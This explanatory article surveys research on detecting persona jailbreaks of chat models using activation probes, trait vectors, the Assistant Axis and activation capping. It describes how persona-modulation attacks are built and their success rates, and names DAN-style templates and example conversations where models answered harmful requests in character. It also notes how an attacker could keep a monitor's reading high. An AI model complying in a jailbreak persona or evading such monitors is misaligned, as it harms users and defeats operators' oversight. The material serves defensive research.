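# Detecting harmful personas in jailbroken language models with activation probes

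## Persona jailbreaks and the ways to detect them

A persona jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI chat model to answer harmful requests by having it play a character who would answer them. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes while processing text. Some of those numbers vary with the character the model is playing, so a probe might detect a persona jailbreak from the change in character, even when the text looks harmless.

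Chat models can change character because of how companies train them. Anthropic describes pre-training as the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text to simulate heroes, villains, programmers and most other kinds of people. Post-training then selects one of these characters, a helpful assistant, which users normally talk to. The model can still play the others if a user coaxes it to.

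### How persona jailbreaks differ from other attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompt by which a user tries to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal of harmful requests. Some jailbreaks look odd. In a suffix attack, a program searches for a string, often gibberish, that the attacker can add to a request to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that the latest models resist these strings better. Translation attacks put the request into a less common language that the model understands but its safety training may barely have covered.

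Attacks that split a harmful task into separate requests are harder to detect. Each request is one that ordinary users also make, and the attacker assembles the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that a filter that judges only the current request, however good, cannot tell these requests from normal use. A persona detector would probably miss the attack too, since the model can answer every request in its default persona.

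A persona jailbreak changes the character the model answers as, while the language stays fluent and the request can stay in plain English. NIST classifies role-play as one of the attacks that pit a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe, and gives the well-known templates "Do Anything Now" (DAN) and "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian" as examples.

### Persona modulation and the prompts it left behind

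*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi et al., 2023) describes a set of persona jailbreaks that still appears in new experiments. Its attack on GPT-4 uses only the ability to send the model messages. The attacker chooses a category of harm, writes a question in that area, invents a character who would gladly answer it, and writes a prompt that makes the model adopt that character. In the paper's running example, the category is disinformation, the character is an "aggressive propagandist" who favours misinformation as a way to move public opinion, and the question, which could be harmless on its own, asks how someone might spread a viewpoint widely.

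Writing a persona attack by hand took one to four hours, so the researchers used a single jailbreak to turn GPT-4 into an assistant that wrote the attacks for them. For one question in each of 43 categories, it produced five personas and three prompts per persona. Each target model answered every prompt three times, giving 1,935 answers per model. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.5% in GPT-4, from 1.4% to 61.0% in Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.9% in Vicuna, an open model. These figures are probably underestimates, because the automatic judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a hand-labelled sample.

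The averages cover a wide range of success rates. Across the three models, the attacks elicited xenophobic text 96% of the time but help with computer malware only 10% of the time. The automated attack was much better at eliciting in-character talk than practical help, though a human who adjusted the prompts and kept chatting got GPT-4 to give instructions for making methamphetamine.

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but researchers still use the prompts, even though the 2023 paper withheld them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) drew 1,100 pairs of persona prompt and question from the set for *The Assistant Axis*, a study of how models represent characters. Most of the attempts still worked on the three open models they tried. They count 44 categories of harm, while the original paper counts 43. Some questions in the set are blunter than the propagandist's, including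 one about how to run a successful ransomware attack.

Shah and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 generally failed to write working persona prompts where GPT-4 succeeded, which suggests that a stronger model today would write better ones. A detector that catches every prompt in the 2023 set has therefore been shown to work only on attacks in the style of that year.

### Activations, directions and probes

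A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta). At each layer, it computes a list of thousands of numbers for each token, called activations. According to earlier research summarised in *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), early layers mostly put a word into its context, middle layers encode meaning, and late layers shift towards choosing the next token. Middle layers are therefore a natural place to look for something as abstract as a persona.

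An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in the same space, along which activations shift when some property changes. Researchers usually find one by averaging activations over examples that have the property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. The projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. With only two numbers per token, an activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The activation (4, −3) has the same length but gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so it has no component along the property's direction. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues is a direction on which a high projection means that the model's state is close to its default assistant character.

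A linear probe does nearly the same calculation. It multiplies the activation by a list of weights, adds a constant and compares the total with a threshold. The difference is that a probe learns its weights from labelled examples, usually by logistic regression. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) built a typical probe from 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They chose which layer to read by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back some of those prompts for testing.

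Activations can contain things that never reach the page. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took harmful questions that two safety-trained models had refused and forced the models to produce their answers from the first few layers instead of the last. Human raters found more harmful answers that way, along with more gibberish. (The personas in that study are the ones a model attributes to its user. The model was, for example, more willing to answer someone it took to be altruistic than someone it took to be selfish.)

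### Prompt, response or activations

A detector can examine the prompt before the model answers, the response as it is generated, or the model's activations in between. Prompt filters include perplexity checks, which measure how improbable a text is. These checks suit gibberish suffixes but are of little use against a well-written character description. Text classifiers, often language models themselves, can judge the prompt, the response or both. NIST warns that such classifiers are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Shared failure is a greater concern for a probe, because its only input is the activations of the model under attack.

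Reading activations could help detect persona jailbreaks because their text can look harmless for long stretches. In one conversation from Lu and colleagues, the opening message casts Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, as an information broker who deals in insider trading. Later the user asks about the character's background and how a hobby trader might do research. A filter that read either question alone would not flag it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* makes the same point about Crescendo, an attack that starts on innocuous topics and escalates step by step. If the model is still in character while it answers a harmless question, its activations might reveal that.

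This argument works best against filters that read one message at a time. A text classifier that reads the whole conversation has the insider-trading message in its input, so the probe has an advantage only when the persona is introduced gradually or in disguise.

Persona jailbreaks may also be hard to tell apart from ordinary role-play, such as asking a model to play a villain from a novel. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assembled 54,591 character portrayals from fictional scenes, with characters from Jean Valjean to Joffrey Baratheon, and tested leading models on 800 of them. Their prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor who must stay in the character's persona and tone throughout, which is close in form to a persona jailbreak.

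Yi and colleagues found that the models played villains less faithfully than moral paragons. Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains, and the models often showed crude aggression when the role called for cunning. A poorly played villain may shift the activations less than a fully successful jailbreak does, but Yi and colleagues scored only the text, so they did not test this.

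Distance from the default character is a crude signal. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. They also doubt that a single linear direction captures everything about the assistant character, some of which may be encoded in the model's weights without appearing in its activations.

### Character, harmful request, compliance

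The angel and demon personas show that detecting a persona change is different from detecting an attack. A detector could track the character the model is playing, the harmfulness of the request, or whether the model complies, and in ordinary cases one of these can change without the others.

| Situation | Character | Request | Does the model comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking question | Default assistant | Harmless | Yes |
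| Blunt request for malware | Default assistant | Harmful | No |
| Villain's speech for a novel | Another character | Harmless | Yes |
| Persona jailbreak with a blunt request | Another character | Harmful | Yes, if it works |
| Propagandist asked how to spread a view | Another character | Harmless in its wording | Yes, and the answer is harmful |

Evidence from model activations supports keeping the three apart. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction in a chat model's activations that governs whether the model refuses. Removing that direction made models answer harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Compliance can therefore be measured separately, whatever character the model is playing.

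Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then measured how three kinds of successful jailbreak moved Llama 3.1 8B along each. DAN, their persona attack, suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness reading intact. PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed harmfulness instead, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both. Once the model had begun to answer, the DAN and PAIR conversations had readings on both directions similar to those of plainly harmful conversations. This signal came too late for the model to change course, but an outside detector could still use it to stop the answer.

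If persona jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal in place, a probe for harmful requests may catch them without detecting the persona, which would weaken the case for persona detection. However, the evidence that the signal remains comes from one persona template, and the persona is likely to matter most when the question is as bland as the propagandist's and the request itself contains little harm to detect. Low activation along the refusal direction is not enough to flag a jailbreak, because harmless prompts do not activate that direction either.

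### True positives, false positives and AUROC

A detector scores each input and flags those that score above a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Suppose five attacks score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40. Among ten harmless conversations, a villain's scene for a novel scores 95, another conversation scores 50, and the other eight score 30 or less. With the threshold at 55, the detector flags four of the five attacks and one of the ten harmless conversations, for a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%.

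AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 5 attacks and 10 harmless conversations in the example make 50 pairs. Each of the top four attacks scores above nine harmless conversations and the last scores above eight, so the attack scores higher in 44 of the 50 pairs and the AUROC is 0.88. Despite this AUROC, an operator who could tolerate no false alarms in this sample would have to set the threshold at 95 or higher and would catch no attacks.

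Operators need low false-positive rates because most traffic is harmless. If 100 conversations in 100,000 are attacks, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones. AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including those nobody would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues found that some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of a particular type at a strict threshold. They recommend setting the threshold so that only 1% of a sample of harmless prompts exceeds it, then reporting the TPR for each type of attack. The sample has to resemble real traffic, because thresholds they set on curated prompts often produced far more false alarms on messages from actual users.

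Even a good TPR may measure how many attack prompts a monitor flags rather than how much harm it prevents. Tehabsim and colleagues checked two standard sets of harmfulness labels by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track usable harm, so they treat their own TPR as a measure of attack prompts flagged. *TERM* (2026), which tests monitors that run while a model is writing, reports its figures with the same caution. A TPR of 90% measured this way includes attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

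## How a persona detector is built from activations

A persona detector consists of a direction in activation space along which activations vary with the model's character, and a rule for when a reading along that direction should raise an alarm. Researchers find the direction by contrasting one trait with its opposite, contrasting the default assistant with many other characters, extracting the main ways in which a set of characters differ, or training a classifier on labelled conversations.

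### Trait vectors

To build a trait vector, researchers have a model answer the same questions in two opposite characters. Runjin Chen and colleagues published the method in 2025, and several teams have since reimplemented it. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used it to study how a model's character affects the way it writes and marks school answers. One of their seven traits is "evil", and a typical instruction was "Your responses should demonstrate evil intentions, focusing on harming people and causing suffering." The instruction goes in the system prompt, the text that sets a model's behaviour before the user's first message. Matching instructions told the model to be good. Each set had five wordings, and the model answered the same 20 questions under both sets.

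A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged every response on a scale from 0 to 100. Wu and Henriksson kept a response only if it scored at least 50 for showing the intended character and at least 50 for coherence. They ran each surviving response through the original model and averaged the activations over the response tokens, which gives one list of numbers, *h*, per response at each layer. The trait vector at a layer is a difference of two averages:

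trait vector = (average *h* of the evil responses) − (average *h* of the good responses)

Because both sides answer the same questions, most of what the activations encode about the topic cancels in the subtraction.

The filter matters because models do not always act as instructed. If half the "evil" responses were polite refusals, their activations would pull the evil average towards the good one. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) call filtering a requirement for a meaningful direction. They built trait vectors at 17 points during the pre-training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, but could build none at the earliest points because the model's text was incoherent or did not express the trait. A developer would have the same problem with a fully trained model that refuses to act evil. *Neural Transparency* (2025) filters a little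 differently. It uses 400 responses generated from five pairs of prompts and 40 questions, and keeps those that scored above 50 on the trait from one side of each pair and below 50 from the other.

A trait vector also depends on which version of the trait the prompts bring out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted their evil responses by a psychologist's four roots of evil: harm done as a means to an end, in response to a wounded ego, in the name of an ideal, or for pleasure. Wounded ego and idealism were rare throughout, partly because of the prompts. A vector built from those responses might therefore react weakly to a character who does harm for a cause, such as, perhaps, Shah and colleagues' "aggressive propagandist".

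Researchers usually check a trait vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations as it writes and seeing whether the trait gets stronger. By this test, the recipe is robust to how the trait is elicited. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited evil through character descriptions, dialogue and narration, and the three vectors raised the judged evil of new text by averages of 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points out of 100, respectively.

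However, steering can change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of finding a direction for risk-taking, one modelled on the trait-vector recipe, in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They steered with each direction, then gave the models personality questionnaires and two gambling tasks. Directions built from descriptions of a character beat random directions in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of 40 gambling tests. Directions built from the model's own gambling choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but barely changed the questionnaire answers.

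If harmful characters work the same way, a trait vector could track how the model would describe itself better than it tracks whether the model is about to help with a crime. The evidence is indirect because Kocielnik and colleagues studied risk-taking and used the directions to steer the model, while a detector only measures activations.

### The Assistant Axis

Building a trait vector requires knowing in advance which trait matters. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues avoids this by measuring how far a model has moved from its default character towards any other.

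The team drew up 275 roles with the help of a language model, such as "gamer", "oracle" and "hive". Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which makes 1,200 responses per role. The questions are harmless but invite different answers from different characters. One is how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

A judge model scored each response from 0 to 3, with 0 for a refusal, 1 for declining the role but offering help, 2 for showing some of the role's attributes while still identifying as an AI, and 3 for playing the role completely. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all response tokens, separately for responses scored 2 and 3, so one role could yield two vectors. They dropped any set with fewer than ten responses, which left between 377 and 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

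For the default character, the model answered the same 240 questions five more times, four times with prompts such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no system prompt. The axis is then:

Assistant Axis = (average activation of the default responses) − (average of the fully role-playing vectors)

The second term is the average of the per-role averages, so a role that passed the judge 20 times counts as much as one that passed 1,000 times.

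Lu and colleagues arrived at this formula after an exploratory principal component analysis (PCA) of the role vectors. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the sober end. The Assistant Axis closely matches this component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Lu and colleagues still recommend the subtraction, because the first component in another model may not line up with the assistant.

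The traits at the two ends of the axis also indicate what it measures. In Qwen 3 32B, those closest to the assistant end include "transparent" and "grounded", and those at the far end include "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic". Much of that contrast is about theatricality, so a calm, professional character who explains how to launder money could plausibly score close to the assistant.

### A worked example

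Suppose each activation has only three numbers. The default assistant's responses average (2, 1, 0) and the role-playing responses average (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0, −1), which has length √(4 + 0 + 1) = √5. Dividing by √5 gives the axis with length one, (2, 0, −1)/√5.

The default average projects to (2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1))/√5 = 4/√5, or about 1.79. The role average projects to −1/√5, or about −0.45. A simple threshold is the midpoint, 0.67, and the detector flags any response that projects below it. A new response with the average activation (0.5, 1, 1) projects to (1 + 0 − 1)/√5 = 0, so the detector flags it.

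The second number is the same in both averages, so it doesn't affect where a response projects on the axis. A response at (0.5, 9, 1) would also project to 0. If the second number encoded whether a character means harm, an angel and a demon would get the same score on the axis, which is roughly what Lu and colleagues found in real models. An "evil" trait vector might point along the second number and separate them.

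### Persona coordinates

One way round this limit is to keep several readings per response. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, build a small set of coordinates from personas chosen for one kind of bad behaviour. For deception they used eight deceptive personas, among them a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker, and the default assistant. Each persona had two versions of its instructions and answered ten questions about situations where someone might leave things out. The calculation runs as follows, at a single layer of Llama 3.2 3B:

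1. Average the activations over the response tokens, then over all of a persona's responses. This gives one vector *v*ₚ for each persona *p*.
2. Subtract the average of all the persona vectors, *m*, to get the centred vectors *c*ₚ = *v*ₚ − *m*.
3. Run PCA on the centred vectors to get the components *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on, ordered by how much of the spread each explains.
4. For a new response with average activation *z*, compute its coordinates as the dot products *z* · *u*₁, *z* · *u*₂ and *z* · *u*₃.

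They also compute a contrast direction, *d* = (average *c*ₚ of the deceptive personas) − (average *c*ₚ of the honest personas), and score a response by *z* · *d*. The centring cancels in this subtraction, so it affects only the PCA, and *d* is an ordinary difference of means.

Deceptive and honest personas separated cleanly along the first principal component, with the default assistant near the honest group. This is informative because PCA uses no labels. However, the sample was small, with 20 responses for each of 16 personas, while the Assistant Axis used 1,200 responses per role.

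Either score can serve as a detector on its own. Mahadik and Skapars also train a logistic regression on the first three coordinates. It has only three weights and a constant to learn, while a probe on raw activations has thousands, so it is less able to overfit to one dataset. These smaller probes did better than raw-activation probes on most of the unfamiliar datasets tested. Their personas cover deception and flattery, so a version for persona jailbreaks would need personas that answer harmful requests.

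Coordinates can also come from hand-picked traits. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses seven, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, to monitor models during further training. Its method takes less compute than the one for the trait vectors above because it needs no generated responses or judge. It pairs five prompts for each side of a trait with 30 questions and reads the activation at the last input token, just before the model would start to answer. It then subtracts one side's average activation from the other's and scales the result to length one.

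Two training runs shifted the same Llama model equally far along the main axis of change, yet one resulting model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. That single measurement could not distinguish them, but the full seven-number profile did. These shifts came from training on new data, which changes the model's weights. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the comparison is only approximate.

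### Probes trained on labelled conversations

A logistic-regression probe skips the question of what a persona is. Given conversations labelled as attacks or harmless, the training procedure looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

probability of attack = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *z* + *b*))

comes out high for the attacks and low for the rest. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, which discourages the probe from relying heavily on a few numbers that happen to separate the training examples.

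The labels determine what the probe detects. A probe trained to separate persona prompts from ordinary requests would detect persona prompts, including harmless role-play if the harmless examples contain none. Labelling by whether the model complied would instead train the probe to detect compliance. Kocielnik and colleagues' gambling result supports labelling by compliance, since the directions that changed behaviour were those built from the model's own choices.

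A probe also learns any accidental difference between its two training sets. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every harmful prompt in the widely used AdvBench collection ended in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless prompts in Alpaca, also widely used, did. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99, so he stripped the punctuation before fitting anything. Persona prompts could cause a similar problem because they tend to be long and to open with "You are". A probe that learned only those features would seem accurate but fail when an attacker wrote a short persona prompt.

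### Turning a direction into an alarm

Most builders of persona directions use a layer near the middle of the model. Lu and colleagues analysed the middle layer, and Wu and Henriksson fixed one layer per model at about half its depth. Nghiem and colleagues instead chose the layer where steering changed the model's text most while keeping it coherent, but the best layer for steering may not be the best for detecting a persona. A detector's builder can compute the score at every layer on held-out examples and keep the layer that separates them best.

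**Token position.** A detector can read activations at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, which lets an operator block the answer. Reading activations over the response happens later but covers what the model did in character. Averaging over the response is the natural choice for trait vectors and the Assistant Axis, which were also built from averages over response tokens.

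Averaging over a whole response can hide a brief change. Suppose that four successive parts of a response have projections of 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 and −1.0 on the axis from the worked example. Their average is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 0.67, so the detector doesn't flag the response. Using the lowest value instead would flag it, but would also flag a harmless answer with a single stray low reading. A compromise is to average over a short sliding window and use the lowest average. With windows of two parts, the averages are 1.8, 1.8 and 0.4, so the detector flags the response.

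Other probes learn how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attention probe, which uses a trained vector to weight the tokens and a classifier to score their weighted average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that this weighting set off too many alarms on long inputs. It replaced the weighted average with the score of the highest-scoring token, and also tried the highest average score within a sliding window.

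For long responses, evidence from a related problem favours using the highest token score. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) covers probes that detect false statements in model answers. On answers of up to 1,024 tokens, taking the highest score over all tokens beat reading at a fixed position by 6.8 to 21.8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). In one model, its lead over averaging grew from 8.1 points at 256 tokens to 12.1 at 1,024. However, a persona usually affects the whole answer, whereas a false statement appears in one place, so averaging probably hurts a persona detector less.

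**Threshold.** The midpoint in the worked example treats missed attacks and false alarms as equally bad. A probability of 0.5, the usual cut-off for a logistic-regression probe, does the same if the probe was trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, as Mahadik and Skapars's was. Most real traffic is harmless, so operators need a stricter threshold to limit false alarms.

A threshold chosen for another purpose can be wrong for detection. To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for its projection on the Assistant Axis. They tried several percentiles of the projections from 912,000 recorded responses, and the 25th worked best, which was close to the default assistant's average. Raising a projection to its typical value does little harm to an ordinary answer, but a detector with that threshold would flag roughly half of the assistant's ordinary responses.

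A detector can judge each turn separately or combine turns across a conversation. Lu and colleagues computed one projection per turn, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply, in conversations of up to 15 turns. An alarm on any single low projection reacts quickly, but it gives a harmless conversation many chances to set it off. If the false-positive rate were 1% per turn and turns were independent, a harmless 15-turn conversation would trigger an alarm 1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14% of the time. Turns in one conversation resemble each other, so the true figure would fall between 1% and 14%. A running average is less sensitive to a single odd reply but reacts late if the model changes character suddenly. Whichever rule operators pick, they have to set the threshold using whole conversations scored with that rule.

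### Six ways to fit a direction

Llorente-Saguer's study measures the effects of several of these choices. It examines directions for harmful requests, not personas, so it only suggests how sensitive persona detectors might be to the same choices.

He tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families. Each family had three versions: the base model, the chat model, and a chat model from which others had removed the refusal direction. He fitted each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. He then tested on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, including 250 harmless ones that only look dangerous. To get one activation vector per prompt, he took the maximum of each dimension over the prompt's tokens.

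Three of the six methods used the labels. The mean difference is the same subtraction used to build trait vectors and the Assistant Axis. The optimised direction starts from the mean difference and is adjusted step by step to increase a smooth version of AUROC, the fraction of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. The angle method scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and a fitted direction, so the size of the activation doesn't affect the score. The other three methods used no harmful examples.

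| Method | Uses harmful examples? | Average AUROC | Average TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction | Yes | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Mean difference | Yes | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle to a fitted direction | Yes | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| First principal component of harmless prompts | No | 0.66 | 1% |
| Angle to the average harmless prompt | No | 0.61 | under 1% |
| Random direction | No | 0.64 | 3% |

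The top three have nearly the same AUROC, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the optimised direction catches nine more attacks in every hundred than the mean difference does. The true-positive rates are uncertain, because 1% of 750 harmless prompts is only seven or eight prompts, and a few unusual ones can move the threshold a long way. For one Qwen model, the estimated true-positive rate was 72%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 84%.

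The random direction had an average AUROC of 0.64 and reached 0.74 on one model, partly because Llorente-Saguer flipped the sign of any unsupervised score that ranked prompts in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.7 for a persona direction on a jailbreak set would therefore prove little without a random direction for comparison.

The failure of the first principal component does not necessarily count against persona coordinates, which also rely on PCA, because the inputs differ. Individual prompts vary mostly in topic and wording, and Llorente-Saguer found the harmful direction nearly at right angles to that variation. Persona vectors are averages over the same set of questions, which removes much of the variation in topic before PCA. Even so, the components that Lu and colleagues derived from roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses.

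The best layer depended on which token the detector read. In the three Qwen2.5 models, which have 24 layers, both projection methods had an AUROC below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, and the selection procedure chose layer 22. A detector placed at the middle layer by convention would have done badly. But when Llorente-Saguer read the last token of a prompt wrapped in the model's chat format (the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends), the best layer for the Qwen2.5 chat model was the twelfth, halfway through, with an AUROC of 0.991.

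The chat format alone made a large difference. Across the four chat models, reading the last token of the bare prompt caught 69% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Reading the last token with the chat format caught 91%, and the original method of taking the highest values caught 81%. With the chat format, the last token comes just before the model's reply, which may be why it carries so much information.

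The two reading methods also produced different directions, about 73° apart at the same layer. Each direction still ranked prompts well when Llorente-Saguer applied it to activations read the other way, with average AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.94, but he doesn't report TPR at 1% FPR for these tests. He concludes that a probe finds a direction that works for one way of reading activations and does not isolate the feature the model uses. It is therefore safest for a persona detector to read new conversations the same way its builder read the examples used to find the direction. For instance, a trait vector averaged over responses may lose accuracy when applied at the end of the prompt.

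Directions can also become outdated after further training. In three of the four families, the mean difference from the base model worked almost as well on the chat model. In Gemma 3, post-training rotated the direction by 73°, and the old direction's TPR at 1% FPR was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a newly fitted one. Trait vectors hold up better when used for steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could still steer the finished OLMo model with vectors from very early in its training, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pre-training. A roughly correct direction can be enough to steer a model towards a trait, but detection at a low false-positive rate needs a much more accurate one.

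## Laboratory measurements: does the persona reading move when a jailbreak succeeds?

A persona direction can help detect jailbreaks only if the reading along it changes when a jailbreak succeeds. In experiments on open models, it usually does. Lu and colleagues found that models further from their default character gave harmful answers more often, and that pushing the models back toward it made many jailbreaks fail. Neither result measures how many attacks a detector would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Some experiments compare a model that plays a character and complies with one that stays in its default character and refuses, so a difference in the reading could come from the character, the compliance or both.

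### Success rates and the two-turn test

Lu and colleagues tried their 1,100 persona jailbreaks on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the question without the persona. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200, so judging errors can't explain much of the gap.

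Some of the questions are harmless on their own, so the low figure without a persona doesn't mean that the models refused almost everything. In one prompt the model plays a business owner who evades taxes, and the question is only about how to reduce overhead costs. In character, Qwen recommended offshore shell companies. The harm in pairs like this comes from the character, so they are where a persona detector should have its biggest advantage over a filter that checks only the question.

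To see whether the reading predicts harm, Lu and colleagues ran two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of 275 roles and answered one of ten questions unrelated to the role. They averaged the activations over the tokens of this reply and projected the result onto the Assistant Axis. In the second turn, the user asked a harmful question. They followed each of the 2,750 openings with 440 different harmful questions, for about 1.2 million second turns in total, and measured the share of each opening's 440 answers that were harmful.

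The further an opening lay from the default assistant, the larger that share tended to be. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so the projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between openings (the correlation squared). Much of the rest depends on which character the model is playing, as with the angel and the demon.

Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while openings far from it sometimes did. A reading close to the default is therefore decent evidence that a model won't give a harmful answer, but a distant reading is only weak evidence that it will. A detector with a threshold near the assistant end would catch most of the risky openings but would also flag many harmless characters.

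The reading came before the harmful question, so an operator could in principle get a warning before any harm occurs. But each point in the correlation averages over 440 answers, which reduces the noise from individual questions. A detector has to classify one conversation at a time, and the correlation between one reading and one answer would be weaker than 0.39 to 0.52.

### The information broker

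In a conversation where Qwen plays an information broker, the projection dropped as Qwen began to answer requests for unethical information in character. It also fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which required Qwen to invent a life story. It rose when the user asked how a hobby trader might do research. After Qwen had given several explanations of this kind, the projection was back in the default assistant's range.

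The user then asked about getting a fake passport. Lu and colleagues ran this step repeatedly, and Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. Its behaviour had therefore partly recovered along with the reading. In the other half, Qwen helped with the passport straight after a reply that looked normal on the Assistant Axis. A detector that judged only the preceding reply would not have raised an alarm, but one that kept the lowest reading of the whole conversation would have.

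This weakens one argument for reading activations, that they might show a model is still in character even while it answers a harmless question. Here the reading did show this when the question was about the character's past, but it rose again when the question was practical. Lu and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary conversations, where the reading depended mainly on the user's latest message. An attacker could keep the reading high by padding a conversation with how-to questions, though the padding seems to weaken the jailbreak somewhat.

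### Steering and capping

The projection could correlate with harm even if the axis had no causal effect on it. A villainous role prompt might lower the projection and separately make the model more likely to comply. Steering tests this by changing the activations while keeping the prompt the same.

Lu and colleagues steered models along the Assistant Axis at a middle layer on every token. Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers much rarer, and the models mostly still engaged with the question but gave harmless answers. When Llama played an eco-extremist, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against a business without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators when steered towards the assistant. Steering the other way made harmful answers slightly more common, until the text began to deteriorate.

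Steering also changed who the models claimed to be, which suggests that the axis tracks character and not only harm. When a prompt told Qwen to act as a debugger and the user asked its name, it answered "Qwen" without steering. When steered away from the assistant persona, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Steering shifts every activation, including those of a model that is behaving normally. Activation capping changes only the ones that have strayed too far. At each layer where it applies, the rule is:

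h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise the projection to τ.

In the earlier example with three numbers per activation, the axis was (2, 0, −1)/√5 and the default assistant projected to about 1.79. Suppose τ is set at that value. The activation (0.5, 1, 1) projects to 0, so the rule adds 1.79 × *v* and produces (2.1, 1, 0.2), which projects to 1.79. The second number is still 1, so if it encodes whether the character means harm, capping does not change that.

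Capping helped only when it covered several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a replay of the broker conversation with capping, Qwen still took the role but steered the user to legal alternatives or refused. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same evaluations they report, so the benefit might be smaller against new attacks.

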